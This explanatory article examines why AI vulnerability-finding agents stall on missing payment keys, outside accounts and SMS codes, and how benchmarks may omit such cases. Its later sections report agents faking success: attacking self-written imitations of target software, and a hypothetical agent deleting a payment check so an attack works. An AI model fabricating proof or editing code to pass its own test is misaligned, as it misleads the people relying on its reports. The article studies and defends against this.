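# What AI vulnerability-finding agents cannot yet do alone: missing accounts, payment keys and SMS codes, and judging what software is meant to do

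## What do vulnerability-finding agents do, and where did they stop?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a program's security rules should prevent, such as reading another customer's orders or running commands on a server without a password. Security researchers call it a zero-day while the software's makers do not know of it or have not fixed it. Some people look for vulnerabilities so the makers can fix them, and others look for them to break in. Until recently, both needed years of training.

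A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, becomes an agent when it is given tools. It can then open files, run commands and operate a web browser, choosing each step from the result of the one before. These agents now find and confirm many vulnerabilities with little help, but two kinds of case still stop them. The first is an environment gap, where the test needs something from outside the model and the software's code, such as a payment key, an account with another company or a code sent by SMS. The second requires an intent judgement, which means deciding whether behaviour is a wanted feature, a mistake or deliberate harm. The agent can observe exactly what the software does, but nothing available to it settles what the makers wanted.

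### The search-and-verify loop

Static analysis means looking for vulnerabilities by reading code without running it. It can cover a whole program with little effort, but it produces false positives, which are reported vulnerabilities that aren't real. For instance, a line that puts a visitor's text straight into a database command looks dangerous, but it may be harmless because another file has already cleaned the text. Dynamic verification means running the software and trying the attack. If the attack works, anyone can repeat it using the input or script that triggered it, which is called a proof of concept.

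Vulnerability-finding agents work in a loop. They read the code, flag something that looks exploitable, install the software, attack it and write a report. They install and attack the software mainly to catch false positives. SecWest's *From Discovery to Patch*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk on one such system, describes false positives, and the hours people spend reviewing them, as a major obstacle to using language models for this work at scale.

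In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) described an open-source system that splits the loop into six stages. They ran it on eight well-known projects, including WordPress and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted the candidates left after each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parsing | A parser extracts every function (a named block of code) | 64,132 |
| 2. Reachability | Ordinary program analysis keeps the functions that outside input can reach | 2,281 |
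| 3. Exposure | A model explores the surrounding code and keeps what an outsider might exploit | 586 |
| 4. Detection | A model works out where the input comes from and what could go wrong | 376 |
| 5. Simulated attack | A model plans attacks for a stranger with a browser and no administrator password | 190 |
| 6. Live test | A model writes an attack script and a disposable environment to run it in | 144 |

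The fifth stage rejected nearly half of what the fourth had flagged, typically because the program cleaned the input, a login blocked the attack, or the attacker could harm only their own data. The run cost $1,461, or about $10 for each of the 144 vulnerabilities that remained at the end. No person intervened, so the evidence for those 144 is attack scripts that a model wrote and a machine executed.

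A narrower study left the last step to a person. WordPress is a free program for building websites, and more than 40% of all websites run on it. Its users extend it with plugins, which are add-ons that other people write. In *Plug 'n' Pray*, Neef (2026) checked the 300 most-installed plugins for one weakness, log files left where any visitor could download them. For each plugin, a script built a fresh WordPress site, installed the plugin and created one account for every type of user. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 then read the code, traced where it wrote log files, triggered the logging on the live site and tried to download the file over the web. The median plugin took five minutes, and the average cost was $0.91.

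Neef rebuilt the sites, checked the 81 findings by hand, and fully confirmed 79. None of the log files was open to attack on a default installation, mostly because the plugins write them only after an administrator turns on logging, so the confirmed findings do not amount to 79 vulnerabilities. The agent ran out of time on 13 plugins. A crude pattern-matching script found seven log-writing plugins that the agent had not reported, six of which were among those 13.

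### Three hundred zero-days in 72 hours

*$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes both limits in its account of a much more productive hunt through the same ecosystem. Researchers from two security companies, TrendAI and CHT Security, built a pipeline in three days and presented it at Ekoparty Miami, a hacker conference, in May 2026. A model did the static analysis, and Docker, a program that runs software in isolated, disposable containers, automatically supplied a fresh installation. For dynamic verification, the agent controlled a Chrome browser through a connector called Chrome DevTools MCP.

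In 72 hours of scanning, the pipeline found more than 300 critical zero-days in WordPress plugins. The researchers checked each one by hand and disclosed them all before publication. Some of the vulnerabilities let a stranger run code on the server without logging in. Others allowed database attacks through lines of code marked with a comment so that code checkers would treat them as safe. In one case the agent found a way to roll a plugin back to an earlier version, then exploited flaws in that version. Steven Yu, a threat research engineer at TrendAI, confirmed that nobody had prompted the agent to combine the two steps or taught it the pattern.

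The project's dashboard logged about 222 million tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill for model use) over 95 tasks. Yu converted that to an average of about $20 per vulnerability, but the figure is hard to reconstruct. At $20 each, 300 findings would cost $6,000, or about $27 per million tokens, whereas Neef's 300 million tokens cost about $258, less than $1 per million. A more expensive model might explain part of the gap, as might a dashboard that covered only part of the campaign. Help Net Security also did not explain how 95 tasks led to more than 300 findings. It seems safest to treat the $20 as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

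It also covers only the computing. Yu said his team took 30 to 60 minutes to check each vulnerability by hand. At that rate, checking 300 findings would take 150 to 300 hours, or about four to eight working weeks for one person. That is two to four times the 72 hours of scanning. At a wage of $60 an hour, the checking would cost $30 to $60 per finding, more than the search itself.

The true total was probably higher, because people also had to look at findings that came to nothing. The pipeline sent researchers only findings that had passed dynamic verification, which removed more than 80% of the false positives. If the static analysis had raised 1,000 false positives, up to 200 could still have reached the researchers. Without the starting number, readers cannot calculate what share of the remaining reports was real.

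Yu described human review as the main bottleneck, and others who receive such reports have felt the same pressure. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reported that submissions to its WordPress bug bounty programme had grown 453% since October 2025. By spring, about 66% of those reports came from researchers who said they had used AI, up from 16% in the first full week of counting, in late 2025. According to *#243* (Wrigley, 2026), a podcast interview with Automattic's head of security operations, WordPress itself now gets several hundred security reports a month, up from a few dozen, and people still review them. Harder exploits also take longer to check. The newsletter tl;dr sec, whose author works with security researchers at OpenAI, reported that a person often needs two to five times as long to understand an exploit as the model needed to find and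 build it.

### Why WordPress plugins are an easy target

Yu told Help Net Security that the cost depends on how secure the code is. WordPress code varies enormously in quality, he said, so finding vulnerabilities in other ecosystems might cost much more than $20 each. Anyone can write a plugin and submit it to the official directory, which lists over 60,000. Help Net Security's figure of more than a million presumably includes plugins distributed elsewhere. Many plugins have a single volunteer maintainer and no security budget. Neef noted that 91% of the WordPress vulnerabilities that came to light in 2025 were in plugins and 9% were in themes (packages that set a site's appearance), while only six vulnerabilities were in WordPress itself.

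Plugins are easy to test as well as poorly defended. Their source code is open, so an agent can read all of it. WordPress is free and runs on a single machine, and one setup script can be enough for hundreds of plugins, as in Neef's study. Many plugins also receive browser requests through the same standard mechanism, which gives an agent an obvious place to start reading. However, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) points out that some web vulnerabilities require a specific configuration or sit in code that is hard to trigger.

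Within two months, it became less clear how far Yu's warning implies that better code is safe. In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a vulnerability in WordPress's core code that lets an anonymous visitor take over a site. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) described it as the first of its kind in WordPress core in almost a decade, and put the search at about ten hours and $25 of computing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, Kues gave the model a clean copy of the source code without its version history and instructed it to run up to four agents for at least six hours. The $25 covers one successful run, so it doesn't show the average cost of a discovery when failed runs are included. Kues still had to pick the target, direct the model, check its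 output and handle the disclosure.

By the end of 2026, agents can take unfamiliar software and find and prove a serious attack on it within hours, for tens of dollars, even when experts have reviewed the code for years. The person directing them need not be an expert. In November, a reporter with no coding experience described using two free models to find a real flaw, in six hours, in a plugin with more than 40,000 active installations (Otto, 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*).

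Neither limit affected the July attack. It works on a standard WordPress installation with no plugins or preconditions, so Kues needed no outside account or key to prove it. It also lets strangers run code on the server, which WordPress's developers clearly did not intend.

### Where the pipeline stopped

Yu named three obstacles, according to the end of Help Net Security's report. One was drag-and-drop page builders such as Elementor, a popular plugin in which the user assembles a web page by moving blocks around with the mouse. This is a matter of operating a graphical interface, and the report expected the next wave of agent tooling to manage it within months. (In late July the web host Anchor Hosting did find a critical flaw in Elementor Pro with an AI-steered search, but finding a flaw in a page builder is not the same as working its editor.)

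The other two limits looked harder to overcome. The agent stops when an exploit needs a working payment key, a valid user account or a code sent by SMS, a gap the report placed "in the environment, not in the model". In other cases, a person first has to define whether a feature is intended or malicious, and the report said more training data will not resolve that judgement.

Help Net Security quoted Yu directly on costs and on the backlog of reports but paraphrased those last two points, so it is uncertain whether the remark about training data is his or the reporter's gloss. The report also gave no count of how many tests each obstacle blocked, and no example of a plugin where it happened. The phrase "a valid user account" is ambiguous too. A script can create any account on a WordPress site that the tester has installed, as Neef's did for every type of user, so Yu presumably meant accounts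 with somebody else's service, or on a site that the tester does not run.

Better-documented evidence partly supports this. Of the 190 vulnerabilities that survived the simulated attack in OpenAnt, 46 failed to reproduce in the live test. Korda and Evron say the cause was typically complicated software dependencies or environment requirements, and they list external infrastructure among the things their containers cannot easily supply. We don't know how many of the 46 needed a key or an account. More than half of the 46 were inconclusive. Some may have failed because each container had only 512 megabytes of memory and two minutes to finish, and some may not have been vulnerabilities at all.

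Korda and Evron built OpenAnt to trace outside input into dangerous operations. From the start, they excluded many flaws that come from missing functions, broken specifications or complex logic across components. They wrote that finding these flaws requires "reasoning about expected program behavior".

WPIDE, a plugin in which Otto found a flaw, is a simple example of what that involves. It lets a site's administrators write code and execute it on the server. In a contact form, this ability would be a critical vulnerability or a sign that someone had planted it, but people install WPIDE to get it. An agent could therefore produce a proof of concept for the code execution that works every time without having found a vulnerability. The flaw Otto did report let an outsider trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes that the administrator never asked for.

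## Why does a missing payment key, account or SMS code stop an agent?

A hypothetical WordPress plugin handles bookings for a physiotherapy clinic. Patients pay by card when they book and can cancel for a refund. The receptionist can link the plugin to a calendar the clinic keeps with another company. When patients log in, they type a code sent to their phone by SMS.

An agent downloads the plugin, installs it on a fresh local copy of WordPress and reads all of its code. It flags a suspected vulnerability in each of these features. The refund code doesn't seem to check whether it has already refunded a booking. The calendar code copies event titles onto an administrator's page without cleaning them, so a title might carry a malicious script. The login feature may accept an SMS code sent to one person's phone as proof that a different patient is logging in. All of these would be worth reporting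 if real, but the agent can't get far enough to test them.

### The refund needs a payment key

The refund code runs only for a booking that the payment provider has confirmed as paid. To charge a card, the plugin sends the provider a request containing an API key, a long secret string that identifies which of the provider's customers sent the request. The provider issues the key, and the clinic pastes it into the plugin's settings. The agent can see in the code which setting holds the key, but that setting is blank on a fresh installation.

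Stripe, a large payment provider, returns an error when a request arrives without a valid key. Its customers also have a publishable key that can safely appear in a web page, but finding it wouldn't help an agent because it can't create charges, according to Stripe's *API keys*. To take real payments, a customer must first verify its business, as Stripe's *Set up your account* explains. Test keys, which move no money, also require an account. An agent could understand all of the plugin's payment code and still lack the secret key, because Stripe generates the key and checks it on its own servers.

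The provider confirms a successful charge separately, by sending the clinic's website a message called a webhook. The plugin checks the message's signature, which depends on another secret. n8n's *Stripe credentials*, a guide for users of a workflow-automation program, strongly recommends setting a secret for each address that receives webhooks, so that the software can check whether they came from Stripe.

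An agent that runs its own site can get past this check by making up a signing secret, entering it in the plugin's settings and using it to sign a fake confirmation. The plugin then marks the booking as paid. But the refund requires a new request to the provider, which fails because the key is blank and the charge never happened.

Whether a patient could collect two refunds also depends on the payment provider, which may refuse to pay back more than the original charge. If it refuses, the missing check in the plugin does little harm. The agent can't tell from the plugin's code whether the provider would refuse, and it doesn't have the provider's code.

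### The calendar needs an account

To link the calendar, the receptionist presses a button, logs in on the calendar company's website and agrees to share the clinic's appointments. The company then sends the plugin an access token, a string that gives it access to that one calendar. The agent can work out exactly how the plugin asks for a token, but accounts exist in the calendar company's records, and only the company can create one or confirm that its holder has agreed to share anything.

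The agent can still create any patient or receptionist account it needs on its own copy of the booking site, as Neef's script did, so it lacks accounts only when someone else controls the server.

Whether an agent has the login it needs can depend on who controls the server. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models that are now old. One attack on Samba, a file-sharing program, failed because it needed a username and password that the agent didn't have. The researchers hosted the vulnerable server themselves and could have supplied a login, but the agent started with only the server's address. They classed the failure as a lack of knowledge that a human expert could fill. That label seems misleading, because a better-informed model wouldn't have known the password either, unless it was weak enough to guess.

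### The login needs a phone

When a patient logs in, the plugin passes a phone number to a messaging company. The company generates a code, texts it to the phone and later tells the plugin whether the patient typed the right one. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US government's standards for online identity, requires such codes to be random, at least six digits long and usable only once, and the login must finish within 10 minutes. The code travels separately from the login to check that the person logging in controls the phone.

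Guessing is very unlikely to work if the website follows those rules. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so ten guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the right one. The standard also requires a limit on failed attempts, and requesting a new code must not reset the count.

But a careless developer may not follow the rules. If a plugin made its own codes from the time of day, an agent could work them out from the source code. If the plugin stored each code in the database before sending it, an agent running its own site could read even a properly random one. Neither method would work on the clinic's plugin, because the messaging company generates and stores the code.

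The agent controls the site, so it could still log a test patient in by other means. That would be enough to test the pages behind the login, which any real patient can reach. It wouldn't help test the suspected flaw in the login itself, that a code sent to one phone might open somebody else's account. For that, the tester needs a phone that receives the message.

Codes from an authenticator app are much less of an obstacle than SMS codes. The app calculates each code from the time and a secret it received during setup, and anyone with the secret can do the same. Aikido's guide *Handling Two-Factor Authentication (TOTP)* describes how a commercial testing agent produces valid codes this way. Codes that arrive by email or SMS need separate arrangements.

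### Lending a key, an account or a code

Yu listed these items as things that stop an agent, but some are harder to lend than others. A payment key is a secret tied to a paying customer. The customer can paste it into a settings page once, and it works for anyone who has it, including a thief, until somebody cancels it.

An account is an identity that another company has agreed to accept. A password may not be enough to use it, because the company can ask for further proof or close the account. An SMS code proves that the user has access to a phone number at that moment, and it soon expires. A person, or software connected to the phone number, therefore has to pass on a new code at every login.

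Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells an agent that tests customers' web applications. Until August 2026, the agent couldn't handle applications that email a code or link at login because, according to AWS (2026), it had no way to intercept those messages. AWS then gave the agent a forwarding address. The application's owner sets up a rule that sends the login emails there, and the agent reads the code and types it in. The announcement mentions no change to the model, which supports Yu's view that gaps like this lie in the environment.

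### Why the agent can't just read the code

The experience of a guest researcher for the website security company Sucuri suggests that even an agent that understood the refund code well would need to run it. Sucuri's *The Illusion of a Lock* (August 2026) describes how the researcher used Claude Opus 4.8 to review dozens of small WordPress plugins, then tried to reproduce whatever the model flagged.

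The lab had two nearly identical WordPress sites, one with the plugin and one without, so any difference in behaviour probably came from the plugin. The researcher saved a snapshot of the site before each test, restored it afterwards, and counted a vulnerability only if it reproduced from a clean snapshot.

Claude rated a suspected SQL injection flaw as highly likely to be exploitable, but the researcher's test did not confirm it. In an SQL injection, text entered by a visitor is run as part of a database command, often because it contains a quotation mark that ends the text early. The plugin accepted a value from visitors who hadn't logged in, cleaned it with a function that leaves quotation marks alone, and put it straight into a database command. The researcher sent an input that should have made the database pause before answering, but there was no pause. The equivalent command worked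 as expected when the researcher ran it directly on the database.

For historical reasons, WordPress adds backslashes to the data that visitors submit, and these make the database treat a quotation mark as ordinary text. Developers normally strip the backslashes out before using the data, but this one had forgotten to, which happened to prevent attacks on the unsafe database command. If a later developer added the missing step without also rewriting the command, the vulnerability could become exploitable.

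Other findings failed for equally small reasons. One flaw seemed to let a stranger run code on the server, but the attack didn't work, partly because the plugin had left out a separator in a file path, so the attack pointed to a folder that didn't exist. Claude also described a permission check that wasn't in the code, an error that could make a vulnerable plugin look safe. Sixteen vulnerabilities survived testing, and most were new.

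Agents that only read code can dismiss real vulnerabilities too. Austin Ginder, who runs the web host Anchor Hosting, gave an example in anchor.host's *My AI Security Pipeline for WordPress Plugins*. Claude had flagged two places where the Gutenverse plugin seemed to let a user plant a script. It tried the first, and WordPress's built-in filter removed the script. Claude was about to reject the second for the same reason when it noticed that the filter works on HTML tags, which the second attack didn't use. It then tested the second, and the script ran in the administrator's browser.

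In both cases the deciding detail was in WordPress, whose source code anyone can read, so a stronger model might have worked out the effect of the backslashes without running anything. With the double refund, part of the answer is on the payment provider's servers, where no outside model can read it.

The Sucuri lab couldn't have tested the refund either, even with a valid key, because its websites had no direct internet access. Isolation like this keeps a stray attack from reaching anyone else, but it also cuts the software off from the outside services it depends on. The lab did confirm a flaw in a real booking system, where a reservation token that was meant to be secret could be predicted. That test presumably needed no outside service, because software on the site generated the token.

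### What a stalled agent does next

An agent that can't reach the refund code may drop the finding. Ginder's pipeline installs the plugin on a fresh site and runs the attack, and "If nothing fires, the finding dies here." That rule would have correctly discarded the SQL injection, but it would also discard a real double refund, because an attack that never started produces the same empty result as one that failed.

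An agent that lacks a payment key, account or SMS code can still report the finding and admit that it has no proof. *SelfOp* (2026) instructs an agent to call an attack "provisional" until the failure has been reproduced on the real target, and "proven" only after it has been reproduced there twice. A crash in a substitute that the agent set up doesn't count.

Some evidence suggests that unproven findings are worth keeping. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for checking roots of trust, the chips and built-in software that verify the rest of a computer as it starts. The pipeline had no such chips to test on, so it ran its attacks in each project's own simulations and test programs. When a simulation couldn't test a suspected flaw, the pipeline left the finding open as "unverified".

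On two of the projects, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, 19 findings were still open at the end. The pipeline had working attacks for 15 of them, and the maintainers confirmed all 15. They also confirmed three of the four that had no working attack, so discarding those four would have lost three real flaws to avoid one false alarm. Four cases are too few for a reliable confirmation rate, and an AI reviewer had already thrown out the weaker candidates.

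Worse, the agent might change the software until the attack works. In the booking plugin, it might delete the line that waits for the provider's confirmation, then request a refund for a booking that nobody paid for, which the plugin would approve. It would then report a serious vulnerability that lets strangers claim refunds without paying. The test would succeed every time, but the vulnerability would exist only in the agent's edited copy.

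Agents have produced convincing false proofs even when they had everything they needed. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the source code of Java programs and descriptions of 20 known vulnerabilities in them, and asked for working attacks. Of 338 runs, 116 appeared to succeed. When the team traced which code had run, only 65 of those 116 had reached the vulnerable part, so 44% of the apparent successes were false.

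Some of these failures began with a poor description of the vulnerability, or with directions that led the agent to the wrong code. In others the agent invented the result. Asked to attack a flaw in a program that unpacks archive files, one agent wrote its own unpacking code with the flaw in it and attacked that instead. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may invent results less often. A missing key could plausibly make the problem worse, since it keeps the agent from doing the task honestly, but the experiment didn't test that.

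Developers of newer systems still guard against it. MacDonald and colleagues automatically compare the project's files before and after each attack, and don't count a finding as verified if the agent changed anything other than test code. A second agent then rejects attacks that replace the code they're supposed to test. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) uses "anti-cheat checks" to catch a simpler trick, rejecting any script that runs a command itself when it should make the target run it. *Antiproof* (2026) applies a similar principle to the whole test environment, requiring evidence to come from the target or the operating system, not the attack program.

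These checks would catch the deleted line in the booking plugin, but they can't supply the payment key, so they can only turn a false confirmation back into an unproven finding. They also depend on an accurate test environment. One attack that MacDonald and colleagues reported worked against simulated hardware, but both maintainers who reviewed it rejected it because the real hardware blocks that kind of access.

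### The agent that asked for a Bluetooth sniffer

An agent can also ask for what it lacks if someone is there to help. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) at Arizona State University used agents to look for vulnerabilities in firmware, the software built into devices. They told the agents to plan their own tests and let them ask a person for help.

Some of the agent's requests were routine, such as asking someone to run a command or install a tool. But it also asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records radio messages between other devices, and recommended specific brands and models. It then needed a person to handle the hardware while it loaded the sniffing software.

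One Bluetooth finding shows why the agent needed to observe real traffic. The agent reported an encryption vulnerability after finding firmware code that filled two encryption keys with zeros, next to a programmer's note that this was to suppress a warning. When it examined captured Bluetooth traffic, it found that the device wasn't encrypting its messages and that the firmware's configuration never activated the code with the blank keys. It withdrew the finding, though the unencrypted traffic may be a separate problem.

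The missing sniffer is a plain example of an environment gap, since the agent identified the exact model it needed but had no way to get it. This gap is easier to fill than those in the booking plugin, because anyone can buy a sniffer from a shop without verifying a business or proving control of a phone number. For web applications, the same team's agents set up local test sites without needing anyone to buy equipment.

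An agent's request for a missing payment key, account or SMS code helps only if someone is there to answer it. Nobody intervened in the OpenAnt run, so a request for a payment key would have gone unanswered.

### Who is running the agent?

The company that makes the booking plugin has few of these gaps. Its developers presumably needed accounts with the payment provider, the calendar company and the messaging company to write and test the plugin. They can give the agent the same access, as long as they also arrange for it to receive the SMS codes.

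A hired tester depends on what the client provides. In mid-2026, AWS's *Provide authentication credentials for penetration testing* warned that without login details its agent could test only public pages. Clients could supply test accounts and the secrets that authenticator apps use to generate codes. The agent didn't support SMS codes, approval requests sent to a phone, physical security keys or logins through another company's account. Aikido offers a way to handle SMS codes, so not all testing agents share that limit.

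Outside researchers such as Yu's team work without the maker's help. They control their own copy of the plugin but have no accounts with the outside services it uses, and testing on the clinic's live website would put real patients' money and data at risk. Signing up for each service in their own names might be practical for one plugin, but Ginder's pipeline audited 918 versions of plugins and themes in a week.

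A criminal can attack the live site without permission, and there the clinic has already installed a working payment key and linked its calendar. Criminals can also steal logins. Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) described malicious code that attackers had hidden in paid WordPress plugins and distributed through the seller's official channels. The code recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in, and searched for the stored secrets behind their authenticator apps. With those secrets, a thief can calculate valid login codes indefinitely. SMS codes are harder to steal this way because each one is new and goes to a phone.

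| Who runs the agent | Payment key | Account with another company | SMS code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plugin's maker | Probably has one from developing the plugin | Probably has one from developing the calendar link | Has phones, but must pass each code to the agent |
| A hired tester | Needs the client to supply one | Needs the client to supply one, and a tool that can use it | Needs the client's help, and a tool that accepts SMS codes |
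| An outside researcher | Missing unless they become a customer of the provider | Missing for outside services, though they can create any user on their own copy | Needs a phone, plus an account with the messaging company to test a local copy |
| A criminal attacking a live site | The site already has a working one | The site may already have a link, and criminals can steal logins | Needs access to the victim's phone, or a flaw that accepts a code sent to their own |

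## Do benchmarks count the vulnerabilities that need outside services?

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and marks the answers automatically, so its builders look for vulnerabilities that behave the same way on any machine. The clinic's double refund would be an awkward choice because everyone who ran the benchmark would need a payment key, and the task could break whenever the payment provider changed its service.

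The best-known benchmarks seem to contain few, if any, vulnerabilities that need outside services. Their tasks come from sources where a vulnerability that needs a payment key, for example, rarely turns up, although no rule excludes it.

### Where the tasks come from

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turns 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects into tasks. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests software by feeding it huge amounts of random input, a method called fuzzing. CyberGym covers only memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and most of the programs are written in C or C++. Each program has built-in checks, called sanitizers, that crash it as soon as such an error occurs.

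An agent receives a description of the vulnerability, the source code from before the fix and a copy of the program to attack. The agent passes if its input crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

The double refund could never appear in CyberGym. Triggering it requires an account with a payment provider, which a fuzzer doesn't set up, and paying a patient twice doesn't cause a crash that a sanitizer could detect. Wang and colleagues had sound reasons for the restriction. They cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. Crashes are also easy to check for automatically. They acknowledge that the benchmark may not capture the full range of vulnerabilities.

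The best score on CyberGym rose from about 20% in 2025 to 97% by August 2026. Such scores should be read with some care, even as a measure of memory bugs. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) audited every task and found inconsistent materials in 338 of them (22.4%). In 110 of those, the description and the patch both pointed to a different bug from the one in the reference crash report. In one run, the model GLM-5.3 had passed 85.3% of the tasks, but its score fell to 78.8% when they counted only attacks that hit the intended bug.

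Some newer benchmarks draw on the same source. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) uses bugs from OSS-Fuzz. *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn bugs into real attacks, takes some of its tasks from CyberGym. It also includes vulnerabilities that people found in other ways, such as by auditing code, but these are in the same OSS-Fuzz projects.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses harder targets: the Linux kernel and two of the engines that run scripts in web browsers. An attack on a browser engine is a script, and an attack on the kernel is a small program, so neither needs an account.

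Web benchmarks come closer to the clinic's plugin. David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, tested a system called MAPTA on 104 challenges from the security company XBOW. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, used CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.)

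| Benchmark | How the builders chose tasks | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Memory bugs that Google's fuzzers found and developers fixed | A description, the source code and a program to attack | The input crashes the old version but not the fixed one | 97% by August 2026 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 344 reports with a working attack and a linked fix | The vulnerable version, ready to run | An AI judge compares the attack's effects on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions | 58%, with GPT-5.5 |
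| XBOW challenges | Small web applications with deliberate flaws | A local web address and a short description | The agent retrieves a hidden string | 76.9%, with MAPTA in 2025 |
| CVE-Bench | Critical web vulnerabilities published in six weeks of 2024 | A running application, plus source code and the flaw's location in AXE's case | An automatic check finds the intended effect, such as a changed database | 30%, with AXE |

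Newer models have probably beaten the three lower scores. OpenAI, for example, has since used SEC-bench Pro to evaluate GPT-5.6.

Cases like the double refund can also drop out because benchmarks require a working attack. In SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues set aside any report that lacked one, then rebuilt the software and checked that the attack still worked. CyberGym reran a known attack for every task. These checks exclude false reports, but they also exclude any vulnerability that nobody could prove because they lacked a payment key.

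Benchmark builders might avoid outside services even when they could get access, because a task that relied on another company's live service would presumably break sooner than a self-contained one. The XBOW challenges run entirely on the tester's own machine, yet David and Gervais still had to repair 43 of the 104 because the software packages had gone out of date.

MAPTA also has tools for reading messages sent to registered email addresses, which might get it past an emailed login code. But for the XBOW challenges, David and Gervais used a simpler version that worked only through the command line and Python, so the 76.9% doesn't measure how much email access helps.

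BountyBench, a set of 40 tasks from 31 projects by Wang and colleagues' count, gives the agent a prepared environment, as the other benchmarks above do. Its builders set up real vulnerabilities by hand, so they could in principle have opened an account with an outside service for one of them. But if a task needed a key, they would have had to supply it beforehand, and the score wouldn't show that the agent couldn't have obtained it alone.

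### Reproducing published vulnerabilities in bulk

Other researchers start with a long list of published CVEs and have agents rebuild the vulnerable software, attack it and prove that the attack worked. The agents' failures could show how often a missing key or account stops them, but so far they don't, partly because the researchers filter the list first and partly because of how they label the failures.

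Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, ran a system called CVE-GENIE on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025. It reproduced 428 (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. The study included only software with public source code, which would exclude a paid plugin whose code only customers can download. The system did much better on libraries (code packages used by other programs), where it reproduced 163 of 224 CVEs, than on web applications, where it reproduced 171 of 383.

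Of the 413 failures, 198 exceeded the limit of either $5 or 45 minutes. About 80% of those ran out of money, and in roughly two-fifths of these cases the agent was still trying to build the project. Setting up the software therefore accounts for at least about 65 failures, or 16% of the total.

The "cost overrun" category shows when an agent stopped, but not what it lacked. An agent that spent its $5 looking for a way around a missing payment key would fall into the same category as one that struggled with a bad installation guide. Ullah and colleagues give one example, the forum software Discourse. None of its CVEs got past the building stage because the installation instructions were on an outside website that the agents couldn't open. Their list of limitations includes graphical interfaces and attacks documented only in images or video, but not outside accounts.

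*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about what it left out. It scored CVEs for how reproducible they looked and marked down those that needed proprietary software or particular hardware. An agent could also abandon a CVE later for lack of information or source code.

The researchers verified 312 of the 554 CVEs in their results, or 56%. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 454.) They published a success rate of 66.2% because they excluded the cases they considered impossible to reproduce. In 42 cases their system built a mock, a stand-in for the real software, because the original was behind a paywall or had disappeared from the internet.

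Two other systems from 2026 also reproduced slightly more than half of their CVEs. *NICE* (2026) reports 58 apparent successes in 110 attempts. Another 34 attempts hit the 90-minute limit, and the cause is again unclear from that label.

In *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid more attention to what a web attack needs beforehand. An attack might require one user to create a private document before another tries to open it, so their system creates the users and data first. It reproduced 112 of the 200 vulnerabilities in a deliberately difficult set, including 59.24% of the web vulnerabilities and 44.19% of the others. Creating users this way works only on the tester's own copy of an application, so it wouldn't supply the clinic's calendar account.

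*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of failures. It gave agents only the CVE number of a flaw in a device such as a router or camera. Each agent had to find the device's firmware, unpack it and get it running on an ordinary computer before it could attack. Five models each tried 30 CVEs three times, for 450 runs in total.

In 45.3% of runs, the agent wrote an imitation of the vulnerable software and attacked that instead ("simulation substitution"). In another 20.7%, it found the vulnerable program but couldn't get it running (a "rehosting gap"), and in 16.7% it never obtained the right firmware. Only 8 of the 150 model-CVE pairs produced a successful attack on the real software.

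Those three categories cover 83% of the runs and all concern the test environment, but they don't show how common environment gaps are. The researchers chose only devices whose firmware was publicly available, so a more persistent or skilful agent could have got further without anyone giving it a key. In these studies, an environment failure usually means that the agent failed to set something up. The studies rarely distinguish this from cases where the agent needed something it had no way to get.

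### What a 90% score can hide

An invented example shows how much the missing cases could matter. Suppose researchers collect 100 vulnerabilities, then remove the 20 that need a payment key, an outside account or an SMS code, because other people couldn't easily repeat those tests. If an agent solves 72 of the remaining 80, the benchmark reports a score of 90%.

If the agent couldn't have solved any of the 20, it can handle only 72% of the original collection, and even with a perfect benchmark score it could handle only 80%.

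The researchers removed a share *s* of the vulnerabilities. An agent that scores *p* on the rest, and would have scored *q* on the removed ones, can solve (1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q* of the whole collection. The benchmark measures only *p*. If *p* is 90% and *q* is zero, the agent can solve 85.5% of the collection when *s* is 5%, and 54% when *s* is 40%.

No published study seems to have measured *s* for outside services. The closest figure is probably Luo and colleagues' count of 42 mocks, or 7.6% of their 554 CVEs. But that count includes software that was no longer available online, which a payment key would not fix, and they had already filtered proprietary software out of their list, so the true share could be higher or lower. It must also vary by type of software, and is likely to be close to zero for a program that unpacks archive files and much higher for plugins that take payments.

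Luo and colleagues' results are a real example of this effect. Their success rate rises from 56% to 66.2% when they exclude some CVEs, although the need for outside services was only one of their reasons for excluding them.

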